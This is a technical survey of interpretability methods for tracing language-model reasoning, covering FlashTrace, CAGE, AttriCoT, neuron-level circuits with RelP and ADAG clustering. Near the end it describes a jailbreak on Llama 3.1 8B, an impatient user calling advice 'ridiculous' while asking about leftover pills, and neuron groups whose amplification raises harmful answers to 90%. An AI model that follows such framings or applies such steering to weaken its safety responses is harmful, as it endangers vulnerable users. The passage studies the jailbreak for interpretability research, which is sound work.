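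Token selection makes tracing two to three times faster, which is useful but small compared with how much the compute grows with length. It would still leave about 700 to 1,100 of the estimated 2,100 H100-hours for a 10,000-token chain. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific tool rather than a real-time check, because it needs orders of magnitude more resources than methods that use only outputs or activations. They also avoided reasoning models, whose searching and backtracking can obscure what happens in a single step. Both detectors have been tested only on chains from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it is unclear how well they would work on the long traces that current reasoning models generate.

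### Links between steps

Neither detector traces how one step leads to another. CRV classifies every step separately. If the model mistakenly writes 98 in one step and adds 7 to it in the next, 98 is just an input in the second graph, and the addition itself is correct. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding all steps after the first mistake. When they checked the labels, most disagreements among the annotators, and between the annotators and the judge, concerned steps that followed an earlier error. The detector can therefore look for the first mistake in a chain, but it has not learned to distinguish new mistakes from inherited ones.

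CIE-Scorer connects sentences, but it bases the edges on sentence order and the similarity of the sentences' vectors. Two sentences about the same quantity get a strong edge even if the model did not use the first when it wrote the second. According to the researchers' formula, each attribution graph is computed on only the question and the current sentence, which would leave out the earlier reasoning. The difference in structure they describe is therefore a difference in similarity patterns, which is only indirect evidence about which steps the model used.

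Measuring the links between steps directly requires interventions or tracing across steps. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides a chain into units, such as sentences, and measures how leaving out earlier units changes the probability of each later one. It then fits a linear model to these changes to score every pair of units. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods. Such scores could show that the model used 98 in its final step, but not which features turned 98 into 105.

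Following the links backwards is also difficult because information from the prompt can pass through many generated tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) found that methods that follow only a limited number of hops credit an answer mostly to the intermediate reasoning, and too little to the part of the image or question that the reasoning came from.

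## FlashTrace: following influence through thousands of generated tokens

Circuit tracing takes too much compute for long answers because it follows individual features through every generated token. A map whose nodes are whole tokens or sentences needs less compute, and it estimates how much each node influenced the text after it. Such maps scale much further than feature graphs but explain less. For a question about a long contract, a token map could show which clause the answer depended on, but not what the model did with that clause.

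*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, a method of this kind for models that reason at length before they answer.

### How reasoning hides the prompt

A method that measures only direct influence gives most of the weight to the last few steps of reasoning and very little to the prompt. Pan and colleagues measured this on Qwen3-8B with a task that requires finding several facts scattered through a long text. As the reasoning got longer, the share of weight on the model's own reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%. The recovery rate, the share of relevant prompt tokens that rank in the top 10%, fell from 26% to below 10%.

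The ranking covers only prompt tokens, so weight on the reasoning doesn't lower the recovery rate by itself. The order of the prompt tokens must have become worse too. One plausible reason is that the reasoning had already used the facts, so the remaining direct influence came from things like the wording of the question. The measurements come from a single example, so the effect could be much larger or smaller on other problems.

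### Explaining a whole span in one pass

The natural remedy is to trace backwards in stages, from the answer to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the prompt. But earlier methods explain one target token at a time, so a chain of 5,000 reasoning tokens needs 5,000 separate attributions. FlashTrace replaces them with a single pass.

This is possible because of how attention moves information. Through one attention head, token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ depends only on token $j$. To get the contribution of $j$ to a whole span $S$ of target tokens, the software can add up the attention weights first and multiply the vector once:

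$$C_{j \to S} = \Big(\sum_{i \in S} w_i\,\alpha_{ij}\Big)\,v_j$$

The number $w_i$ is the importance of target token $i$, and it is 1 for every token of the answer. FlashTrace then compares the contribution with $Y$, the weighted sum of the target tokens' own vectors:

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; \lVert Y \rVert_1 - \lVert Y - C_{j \to S} \rVert_1\right)$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, so the score measures how much shorter $Y$ would be without the contribution. If $Y$ is (4, −2) and the contribution is (3, 0), removing it reduces the length from 6 to 3, so the score is 3. Removing a contribution of (−1, 0) would make $Y$ longer, so its score is 0. The software adds the scores over all heads and layers and scales them to get each earlier token's share of the weight.

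With $M$ target tokens, $N$ tokens in total and a model of width $D$, explaining the target tokens one at a time takes about $M \times N \times D$ operations per layer. FlashTrace takes about $N \times (M + D)$, which is about 2,250 times fewer operations for 5,000 target tokens and a width of 4,096.

### From the reasoning back to the prompt

The first pass explains the answer and leaves most of the weight on the reasoning. In the second pass, the reasoning tokens become the target, and each one's weight from the first pass becomes its importance $w_i$. This gives a new map of the prompt and the reasoning, and the software can repeat the process. If $A^{(k)}$ is the map of the prompt from pass $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of the weight that this pass left on the reasoning, the final map is

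$$A = A^{(0)} + \rho_0\,A^{(1)} + \rho_0\,\rho_1\,A^{(2)} + \dots$$

Every pass after the first is a recursive hop. Pan and colleagues used one hop in their main experiments.

Suppose the prompt is "Anna has 3 apples. Ben has twice as many. It is Tuesday." and the question is how many apples they have together. The model writes "Ben has 6", then "3 + 6 = 9", and answers "9". In this example, with invented percentages, the answer gets 80% of its direct influence from "3 + 6 = 9", 10% from "Ben has 6", and 5% each from the sentences about Anna and Tuesday. The step "3 + 6 = 9" gets 75% from "Ben has 6" and 25% from the sentence about Anna. The step "Ben has 6" gets 50% each from the sentences about Anna and Ben.

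| Sentence | Weight after the first pass | After one hop | After two hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna has 3 apples | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Ben has twice as many | 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| It is Tuesday | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ben has 6 (reasoning) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 + 6 = 9 (reasoning) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

After the first pass, the irrelevant sentence about Tuesday has as much weight as the one about Anna, and the one about Ben has none. The first hop moves 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 from "3 + 6 = 9" to "Ben has 6". The sentence about Ben ranks above the one about Tuesday only after the second hop. The example assumes that scores simply add up. FlashTrace adds the target tokens' vectors before scoring them, so its numbers would differ somewhat, and target tokens with opposite vectors could partly cancel.

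A long chain of thought may need many hops. If every pass leaves 90% of the weight on the reasoning, the first pass and one hop together trace only 19% of the weight to the prompt, and tracing half of it takes seven passes.

### Speed and memory

Pan and colleagues timed the methods with a 100-token prompt and up to 5,000 generated tokens. At 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a server with five Nvidia A800 chips. The fastest earlier method, Information Flow Routes (IFR), took over 38 minutes, more than 130 times as long. FlashTrace uses the same kind of score as IFR, so most of the speed-up comes from treating the span as a whole.

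The speed-up is much smaller when the earlier methods have little text to explain. In a test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, those methods only had to explain the final answer. With 4,096-token prompts, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds and IFR took 12.7, while AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the network, took 2.6.

Attention weights also take up a lot of memory, because their number grows with the square of the text's length. On Qwen3 4B with 2,048 tokens, storing them brought peak memory to 35 GB. Recomputing them one layer at a time reduced this to 13 GB but made the method 42% slower.

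### How well the maps find the relevant text

Pan and colleagues tested accuracy on prompts in which they knew the relevant passages. Most came from RULER, a benchmark that hides facts in long, unrelated text. In the variable-tracking task, the prompt contains scattered assignments such as X1 = 12345 and X2 = X1, and the model has to follow the chain. The prompts had 1,024 tokens, and the researchers kept only problems that Qwen3-8B answered correctly, usually 100 per task. The table shows recovery rates.

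| Task | FlashTrace | IFR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 hidden facts | 48.3% | 47.1% | 39.9% |
| Find 8 hidden facts | 7.5% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Follow 4 variable assignments | 75.5% | 25.3% | 22.9% |
| Follow 10 variable assignments | 51.4% | 15.5% | 17.3% |
| HotpotQA | 38.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |

FlashTrace does far better than the other methods on variable tracking, but the methods are much closer on simple retrieval, and none works with eight hidden facts. The top 10% of a 1,024-token prompt is only 102 tokens, so no method could reach 100% when the relevant passages are longer than that.

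For tasks without known relevant passages, the researchers removed prompt tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly the model's original text became improbable. This measure, RISE, is lower for better maps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, FlashTrace and IFR scored almost the same, 0.348 and 0.354. On MorehopQA, whose questions need at least three steps, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and IFR 0.146.

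Feature graphs explain a single output token, which can be a poor substitute for explaining the whole answer. When the researchers attributed only the last token of the HotpotQA responses, the recovery rate fell from 38.4% to 16.1%.

The accuracy tests use shorter prompts than the timing tests, at most 4,096 tokens. FlashTrace's RISE score improved from 0.036 at 2,048 tokens to 0.025 at 4,096, which Pan and colleagues take as a sign that it suits long prompts. But IFR and AttnLRP improved too, so RISE scores may simply get better as prompts get longer.

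### Does the recursive hop help?

Pan and colleagues' comparison on MorehopQA doesn't support their claim that one hop significantly improves the maps. MAS is a version of RISE that also penalises scores of the wrong size.

| Method | RISE | MAS |
|---|---|---|
| FlashTrace, no hops | 0.127 | 0.209 |
| FlashTrace, one hop | 0.128 | 0.205 |
| FlashTrace, two hops | 0.130 | 0.206 |
| FlashTrace, three hops | 0.133 | 0.209 |
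| Tracing every reasoning token separately | 0.116 | 0.193 |

The version without hops beats IFR's 0.146, so on this dataset FlashTrace's lead comes from scoring the whole answer at once. The first hop did move weight from the reasoning to the prompt, but apparently this changed the ranking of the prompt tokens very little. The hops may matter more for variable tracking, where the answer depends on a long chain, but the researchers report this comparison only for MorehopQA.

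Tracing every reasoning token separately gave better maps but took 11.2 seconds instead of 0.72. The extra time seems worthwhile for a short chain of thought.

### CAGE: adding up every path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow all the paths through the generated text. Their method, CAGE, takes any existing attribution method and applies it to each generated sentence in turn. The result is a table $W$ with a row for each sentence and a column for each possible source. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales every row of a generated sentence to add up to 1. The total influence along paths of every length is then

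$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum ends after finitely many terms because a sentence can only depend on earlier ones. In the apples example, the answer's row of this result gives the three prompt sentences 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the same weights as after two hops. Walker and Ewetz call the table an attribution graph, but its nodes are pieces of text.

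CAGE was tested with five base methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On mathematics problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, the measure was attribution coverage, the share of relevant sentences that got roughly an equal part of the weight. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The weakest base methods gained the most. With a method that removes one sentence at a time, coverage on Qwen3 4B rose from 0.19 to 0.44, while the strongest base method on Qwen3 8B stayed at 0.58. CAGE also did better in every removal test, including on MorehopQA, where extra hops didn't help FlashTrace. CAGE and FlashTrace were tested with different base methods and text units of different sizes, so FlashTrace's first pass may have left less to improve.

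*Tracing the Evidence*, a study of images, gives more evidence for following all paths. In one example, an officer's cap was important for the answer, but its influence passed through words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct influence ranked the image patch with the cap 164th of 176. Following only the strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd. Across the study's benchmarks, removing the indirect paths hurt the method more than removing any other part.

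CAGE scales each row to add up to 1, so it still attributes a sentence that the model wrote mostly from memory entirely to earlier text. If a model that has read only "Dallas" writes that the state capital is Austin, the map attributes the whole statement to the prompt, including the part that came from the model's knowledge of Texas. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any sentence that made the output less likely. A feature graph can show both the model's own knowledge and these negative influences.

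### AttriCoT: removing one step at a time

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, scores earlier units of text by leaving them out. The units are sentences or lines of the prompt and paragraphs of the model's output. The method needs only token probabilities, not the model's internal activations. One run without a given unit gives the probability of every later unit, so with $S$ prompt units and $T$ output units, $S + T$ runs are enough to score all pairs.

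In AttriCoT's linear model, each earlier unit adds a fixed amount to the average log-probability of a later unit's tokens. With the default settings, the fit has an exact solution, and a unit's score is the fall in that average when the unit is removed. If removing "Ben has 6" lowers the average log-probability of "3 + 6 = 9" from −0.1 to −1.1, the score is 1.

The researchers tested AttriCoT on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by removing up to 20% of the earlier units, highest-scoring first, and measuring how far the log-probability of a later unit fell. The closest competitor was the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which measures the change in the model's whole probability distribution at each token. On GSM8K, AttriCoT's results were 3% to 19% better than the stronger version of that method. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the two were close, and the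 older method was slightly ahead on one model. Because both methods and the test work by removing text, the test probably favours them over the other approaches.

Scoring a step by removing its text can understate its importance. Without "Ben has 6", the model may work out the 6 again from the prompt. If the reasoning states a result twice, removing one copy changes little, so both copies get low scores. Also removing random pairs of units doubled the number of runs and improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%. More pairs would probably not solve this problem, because a linear model can't represent a case in which either of two copies is enough.

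AttriCoT needs little compute compared with a feature graph. A 10,000-token chain with 330 steps and ten prompt units takes about 340 forward passes, while a single graph with the budget used by Zhao and colleagues can take 4,096 backward passes. But each AttriCoT run covers nearly the whole text, so total compute still grows with the square of the chain's length. The researchers merged longer chains into 100 steps, mainly because the test needs many more runs than the method.

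The scores also show that a step's influence on later steps in the chain falls quickly over the first few steps, then levels off into a long tail. The prompt matters a lot at the beginning, less after about a fifth of the output, and more again in the second half. The researchers think models go back to the question at that point to check their answer.

### Choosing positions for a feature graph

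A token map could show where a feature graph is worth computing. Pan and colleagues suggest using FlashTrace to find the important parts of the prompt and then analysing the features only there. They report no experiment testing this, and nobody else seems to have published one.

The idea could also work for generated text. In the apples example, a researcher would compute graphs for the "9" in the answer, the "9" in the reasoning and the "6", and skip the other tokens. At the speed of the image graphs, five graphs for a 10,000-token chain would take about 30 H100-hours, compared with 2,100 for one graph per step.

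Two existing methods are similar. Shen and colleagues select a few tokens per sentence before building a graph, but they don't trace which sentences the final answer depended on. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) instead computes influence between transcoder features first, then adds it up for each pair of tokens. This gives a token map but saves none of the computation needed to trace features.

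The choice of position can matter, though not on every task. On Boolean problems, the AUROC of Zhao and colleagues' error detector fell from 75.9 to 68.7 when they computed the graphs one step earlier.

Errors in the two stages would multiply. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three positions and the map has a 70% chance of finding each one, which is close to FlashTrace's recovery rate on the easier variable-tracking tasks. If the misses are independent, it finds all three 34% of the time. If each graph carries 60% of the influence through features, about 22% remains after all three graphs. On average, the combined method would explain about 7% of the influence along the chain. These are rough assumptions, but the total falls quickly as the chain gets longer.

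A missed position is also harder to notice than a poor reconstruction, because a graph has error nodes where the transcoder fails but nothing marks a position that nobody traced. Pan and colleagues write that FlashTrace tends to spread weight thinly when many tokens each contribute a little, so it may rank important ones too low. They also note that it can give formatting and connecting words more weight than they deserve.

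FlashTrace and most feature graphs treat the attention weights as fixed, so both could miss a word that matters mainly because it changes where the model attends. AttriCoT reruns the model without the word, so attention can change and its scores include the effect. It may therefore be the better first stage, even though it traces influence only to a paragraph or sentence.

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) traces influence towards the answer through a graph of attention weights, and its researchers expect this graph to become noisier in long contexts, such as those of 16,000 tokens or more.

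A first test could use chains of about 200 tokens, which are short enough to trace in full. Researchers would compute a feature graph for every token and join the graphs into one. They could then check how often the token map identifies the most influential positions, and whether it beats a simple rule such as tracing the last token of each step. Switching off features at the chosen positions in the original model would show whether the model relied on them.

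## Tracing through a model's own neurons, without a transcoder

A feature graph depends on a transcoder trained for the particular model being studied. Training a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma 2 9B would take thousands of H100-hours. If researchers could trace circuits through neurons, which are already part of the model, they would not need to train a dictionary or retrain it when a developer updates the model. All of a layer's neurons together also give the MLP's exact output, so there would be no reconstruction error and no error nodes.

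The usual objection is that neurons are polysemantic, which would make a graph of them unreadable. The evidence on how serious this is conflicts.

### Two findings that seem to disagree

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoders with raw neurons. They set every neuron with an activation below a threshold to zero, and repeated this for a range of thresholds. A higher threshold leaves fewer neurons, which tend to be easier to interpret, but discards more of the computation. On every metric, both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders did much better than the neurons at any threshold. The researchers still expected graphs of raw neurons to produce interesting results.

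Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that a circuit made of neurons can be as small as one made of sparse autoencoder features and explain a behaviour equally well.

### Which numbers count as neurons

Part of the improvement comes from looking at a different place in the MLP. Llama and many other current models use a gated MLP, which computes

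$$h = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x, \qquad y = W_{\text{down}}\,h$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that multiplies a number $z$ by $\sigma(z)$, a factor between 0 and 1. The vector $h$ has one entry per neuron, or 14,336 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. The output $y$ has 4,096 entries, the width of the model, and each is a weighted sum of all 14,336 neuron activations.

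Earlier comparisons used the entries of $y$ as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the entries of $h$ and got circuits about 100 times smaller for the same accuracy. They argue that training tends to line up concepts with single entries of $h$ because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately, and that nothing similar favours single entries of $y$.

Neurons in a gated MLP can have negative activations, unlike transcoder features, and a neuron's positive and negative activations often occur in different contexts. For example, one neuron in layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The researchers therefore describe the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately.

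### How RelP scores a neuron

To choose the neurons for a circuit, the researchers need to know how much each one contributed to the output. Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output gives a rough estimate, but the gradient can change a lot between zero and the actual activation. The standard remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several steps. The researchers used ten steps, which required ten backward passes.

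RelP (relevance patching) needs one. Arora and colleagues developed it at the same time as another team and kept that team's name for it. The model runs forwards as usual, and RelP changes only the backward pass:

- It treats attention weights and normalisation as constants, as an ordinary attribution graph does.
- It treats the factor $\sigma(z)$ in SiLU as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the MLP multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

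The halving prevents double counting. Suppose the input is a single number $x = 1$, the gate computes $3x$, the other branch computes $2x$, and the frozen factor is 0.95. The neuron's activation is $0.95 \times 3x \times 2x = 5.7x^2$, or 5.7. The gradient is $11.4x$, so input times gradient gives 11.4, which halving corrects to 5.7. Without this rule, the contribution of a path through ten MLPs would be $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times too large.

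The score of a neuron $v$ is then

$$\text{score}(v) = v \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is the number to explain, such as the sum of the five highest logits. If the researchers have a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, they replace the first $v$ by the difference between its activations on the two prompts.

A single backward pass scores every neuron on every token. For their case studies, Arora and colleagues kept the neurons that scored at least 0.5% of $m$, and removed by hand 12 neurons that appeared at many tokens in every dataset. They calculated the edges between the remaining neurons in the same way, blocking the gradient at the MLPs in between so that each edge measures only a direct effect.

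The method is practical because it filters neurons before computing edges. Most neurons are non-zero on most tokens, so a 1,000-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B has up to 459 million combinations of neuron and token, whereas the largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku would have about 235,000 active features at that length. Computing edges between all the neurons would be infeasible, but the first pass discards nearly all of them. However, a fixed threshold may work poorly on long prompts. If hundreds of tokens each contribute a little, as in the image prompts, every neuron involved could fall below 0.5%.

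Like other graphs with frozen attention, a RelP graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, and researchers still need interventions to check the graph.

### Choosing between "have" and "has"

The main test uses a benchmark on subject–verb agreement. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". The circuit is meant to explain the difference between the logits of the two verbs. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers scored the neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. They worked mainly with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

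To test a circuit, they kept its neurons and set all the others to their average activation over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

The term $m(\text{nothing})$ is the result with every neuron set to its average. If the preference for the right verb is 4 in the full model, 3.6 with the circuit alone, and 0 with every neuron averaged, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should remove the preference.

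On Llama, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, and the researchers say that roughly 100 are enough to control the behaviour. They count the same neuron on two tokens as two neurons. With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features. RelP closed this gap because it helped the neurons a great deal and the autoencoders little or not at all. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them on single sentences instead of pairs, which matters because few real prompts have a natural counterpart.

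Pruning the edges preserved less of the preference than pruning the neurons did. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers kept about a tenth of the possible edges and retained just over 80% of the preference. Edges chosen with Integrated Gradients did worse.

Subject-verb agreement is a narrow task in which the model chooses between two forms of one verb in sentences built from templates. The test also leaves attention running, so heads can still carry information about the noun to the end of the sentence, and they aren't counted in the circuit's size. A refusal or a piece of reasoning may therefore need more than the few hundred neurons found for agreement.

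RelP's advantage also depends on which model components are scored. On a public benchmark for finding which attention heads and whole MLPs a task relies on, its average error was 0.08, the same as an older gradient method that also needs no averaging over steps. IFR, which computes the kind of score FlashTrace uses, had an error of 0.59.

### From Dallas to Austin again

The second test repeats the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, now as one of 50 similar questions put to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For Dallas, 257 neurons passed the threshold. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups that Ameisen's team had found with transcoders in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

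The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The most surprising result came from a single neuron in layer 23, whose automatic description is about the word "is" when a text refers to state capitals. Varying its activation between zero and twice the original value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas", on a majority of the 50 questions.

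The single-neuron test is stronger evidence than the six groups because it covers the whole dataset. The researchers knew from the earlier work which groups to look for, and they chose 23 of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold. The six-step explanation leaves out the other 234.

### Why the findings differ

The two studies differ in at least four ways, and none of them requires either result to be wrong.

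| | Ameisen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for keeping a neuron | High activation | Large effect on the output |
| Comparison | Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders | Sparse autoencoders |
| Text | Varied pretraining-style prompts | Templates for one task |
| Main question | How much of the model can readable units explain? | How few units does one behaviour need? |

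The rule for keeping neurons is probably the most important difference. A neuron with a small activation can have a large effect if its output vector is long or points in a direction that later layers respond to strongly. A threshold on activation removes such a neuron, but RelP keeps it. Taken literally, Anthropic's rule would also remove every negative neuron. Of the 23 neurons in the Dallas circuit, 13 are negative, including the one in layer 23. Anthropic hasn't published which kind of MLP its models use, so this may matter less for them. More generally, Arora and colleagues object that Anthropic never tested the obvious alternative of keeping the whole tracing method and replacing the transcoder features with neurons.

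Even if neurons match autoencoders, they may not match transcoders. Matching cross-layer transcoders would be harder still, because a neuron graph needs at least one neuron each time the model amplifies a concept.

Finally, the metrics measure different things. A graph that counts every neuron as an explained unit has no error nodes, so its replacement score is 1 by definition. The score is informative for neurons only after someone decides which of them are readable. Ameisen and colleagues decided this with the activation threshold, which they set for their graphs at the point where the neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. Arora and colleagues measured how few neurons are needed, not how readable those neurons are.

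The main unresolved question is how RelP-selected neurons compare with transcoder features. Neither study compares them on the same model and prompts, with the same number of nodes, and scores both for faithfulness and readability. Llama 3.1 8B would be convenient for this comparison, because Zhao and colleagues have already trained per-layer transcoders for its chat version. Arora and colleagues suggest that gated MLPs and mixture-of-experts designs have made neurons sparser. If so, the answer may differ between older and newer models, and neurons could be the better choice for the mixture-of-experts models on which transcoders have done badly.

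### The reader's time

Even a perfect graph would take work to interpret. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which announced the company's circuit-tracing work, says that understanding one circuit takes a person "a few hours", even when the prompt has only tens of words. It adds that reaching the thousands of words in a modern chain of thought would take better methods and perhaps help from AI.

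At three hours per graph, reading the 330 graphs for a 10,000-token chain, one for each step, would take about 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work. A practised reader would speed up as the same features recurred. But this estimate covers only one answer, and it assumes that one graph per step is enough.

Much of the time spent analyzing a graph goes into labeling and grouping its nodes. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In an acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, three features are active on the word "Digital", each for a different use of capital letters or a different context. The researchers merge them into one supernode because the features connect to the same later nodes and only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. On another prompt, the differences between these features might be what matters.

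The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method covered all the groups they needed. Labels are also error-prone. The researchers at first thought one feature represented "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They discovered this only because addition has so few inputs that they could test them all.

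Neurons make a circuit harder to read. Tracing one short question about Dallas produced 257 of them, and their automatic descriptions can be unhelpful. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama that affect the answer to an addition problem only when the sum ends in a particular digit. The description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 is about years in texts on US presidents. The years it mentions do end in 7, but a reader would be unlikely to guess the neuron's role in arithmetic from it.

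### ADAG: profiles, clusters and descriptions

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the same team, describes a pipeline meant to automate the reading. It takes a set of prompts and produces a graph of labelled groups. The pipeline uses neurons and RelP, although its later steps would also work with transcoder features.

Units are usually labeled by the text that activates them most and the tokens they directly promote, but these labels can miss effects further from the token where the unit is active. In a test of 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early layers had a similar problem on the output side, where the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was on an earlier token more than half the time.

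ADAG instead gives each neuron an attribution profile for every prompt, which consists of two lists of numbers:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = v \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{logit}_j}{\partial v}$$

The input list shows how much each token $i$ of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation $v$. The output list shows how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each likely next token $j$. Two neurons belong together if they have similar input lists and similar output lists.

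To measure this, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity between two neurons' input lists and between their output lists, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words and have an input similarity of 0.9. If their output similarity is 0.6, the harmonic mean is 0.72. If it is −0.6, because one neuron promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, the result is 0, which keeps the two apart. An ordinary average would instead give 0.15. ADAG averages the similarity over all prompts on which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into groups with strong internal connections. A person has to choose the number of groups.

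With 64 groups on the state capitals, the method never put neurons with opposite effects in the same group. Applying the common k-means algorithm directly to the profiles produced groups of very uneven size, in which 10.3% of pairs had opposite effects. The method's groups are not sharply separated, though, as their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and far apart, was only 0.19.

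### How good are the descriptions?

A language model writes several descriptions of each group. A second model, given only a description and the prompts, predicts the group's profile. ADAG scores each description by the correlation between the predicted and actual profiles, and keeps the one with the highest score.

The researchers compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. On the input side, the language model averaged 0.774 and the expert 0.779. On the output side, the model scored much higher, at 0.812 to the expert's 0.648.

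This comparison favours the model because ADAG used the same score to pick the best of 20 attempts and to measure the result, and a language model did the scoring. The result is still useful, since researchers would want to hand over the work of reading the profiles of hundreds of groups.

The labels seem less stable than the scores suggest. The paper lists all 64 groups and separately gives steering results for about half of them, and a group's short label sometimes differs between the two. Group 8 is "not[factual city answers]" in the steering results and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the full list. Both labels describe neurons that suppress an answer, but a reader would expect the first group to suppress city answers in general and the second to suppress only Phoenix.

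### Steering the automatic groups

In a complete run on the state capitals, switching off the group labelled "capital city first token" changed the answer to the Dallas question from "Austin" to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4%. Switching off "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%. Most of the other groups made almost no difference. On a question whose answer is Atlanta, the model seems to lean towards the wrong answer, "Georgia". Switching off the group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, so that label correctly described the cause of the mistake.

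The method also ran on Qwen3 32B, which appears to be larger than any open model with public transcoders on every layer. Qwen's neuron groups looked cleaner than Llama's, although Qwen has more neurons. Switching off the group for Austin and Dallas reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. This test covered only one question, but neurons have a clear advantage in cases like this because nothing has to be trained first.

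The method worked less well on addition. The researchers traced 10,000 problems on four H100s in about six hours, or roughly nine seconds of chip time per problem, and divided the neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, they found plausible groups, such as one for sums near 42, but switching off or doubling any single group didn't change the top answer. Models seem to add using many rough rules in parallel, so removing one may not change the answer. The groups could also be too small.

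The most practical test concerns a jailbreak that automated testing had found earlier. A user in a hurry complains that the model has given "ridiculous" advice and asks what to do about some leftover pills, and Llama 3.1 8B sometimes answers dangerously. The researchers traced about 150 rewordings of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and changed one group at a time on the original prompt. The table shows the share of 50 answers that a judge model classed as harmful, which was 28% without any change.

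| Group, by its automatic label | Switched off | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their labels suggest. One is active on the word "pills" and pushes the model towards a safe reply. The other responds to the word "ridiculous" and pushes the model away from a safe reply. The large effect of "ridiculous" is surprising, but it also appears across the rewordings, where the jailbreak succeeded more often on prompts that gave this group more influence (a correlation of 0.71).

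The last two labels suggest the opposite of what the interventions showed. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their share. The automatic descriptions therefore save time but don't replace the interventions. Some of the changes also damaged the model's writing. With the "pills" group off, 21% of answers were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

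### Building a readable model from the start

Developers could also train a model to have readable units instead of looking for them in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a small model's weights to be zero during training, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, they could cut the model down to a circuit small enough for a person to follow connection by connection.

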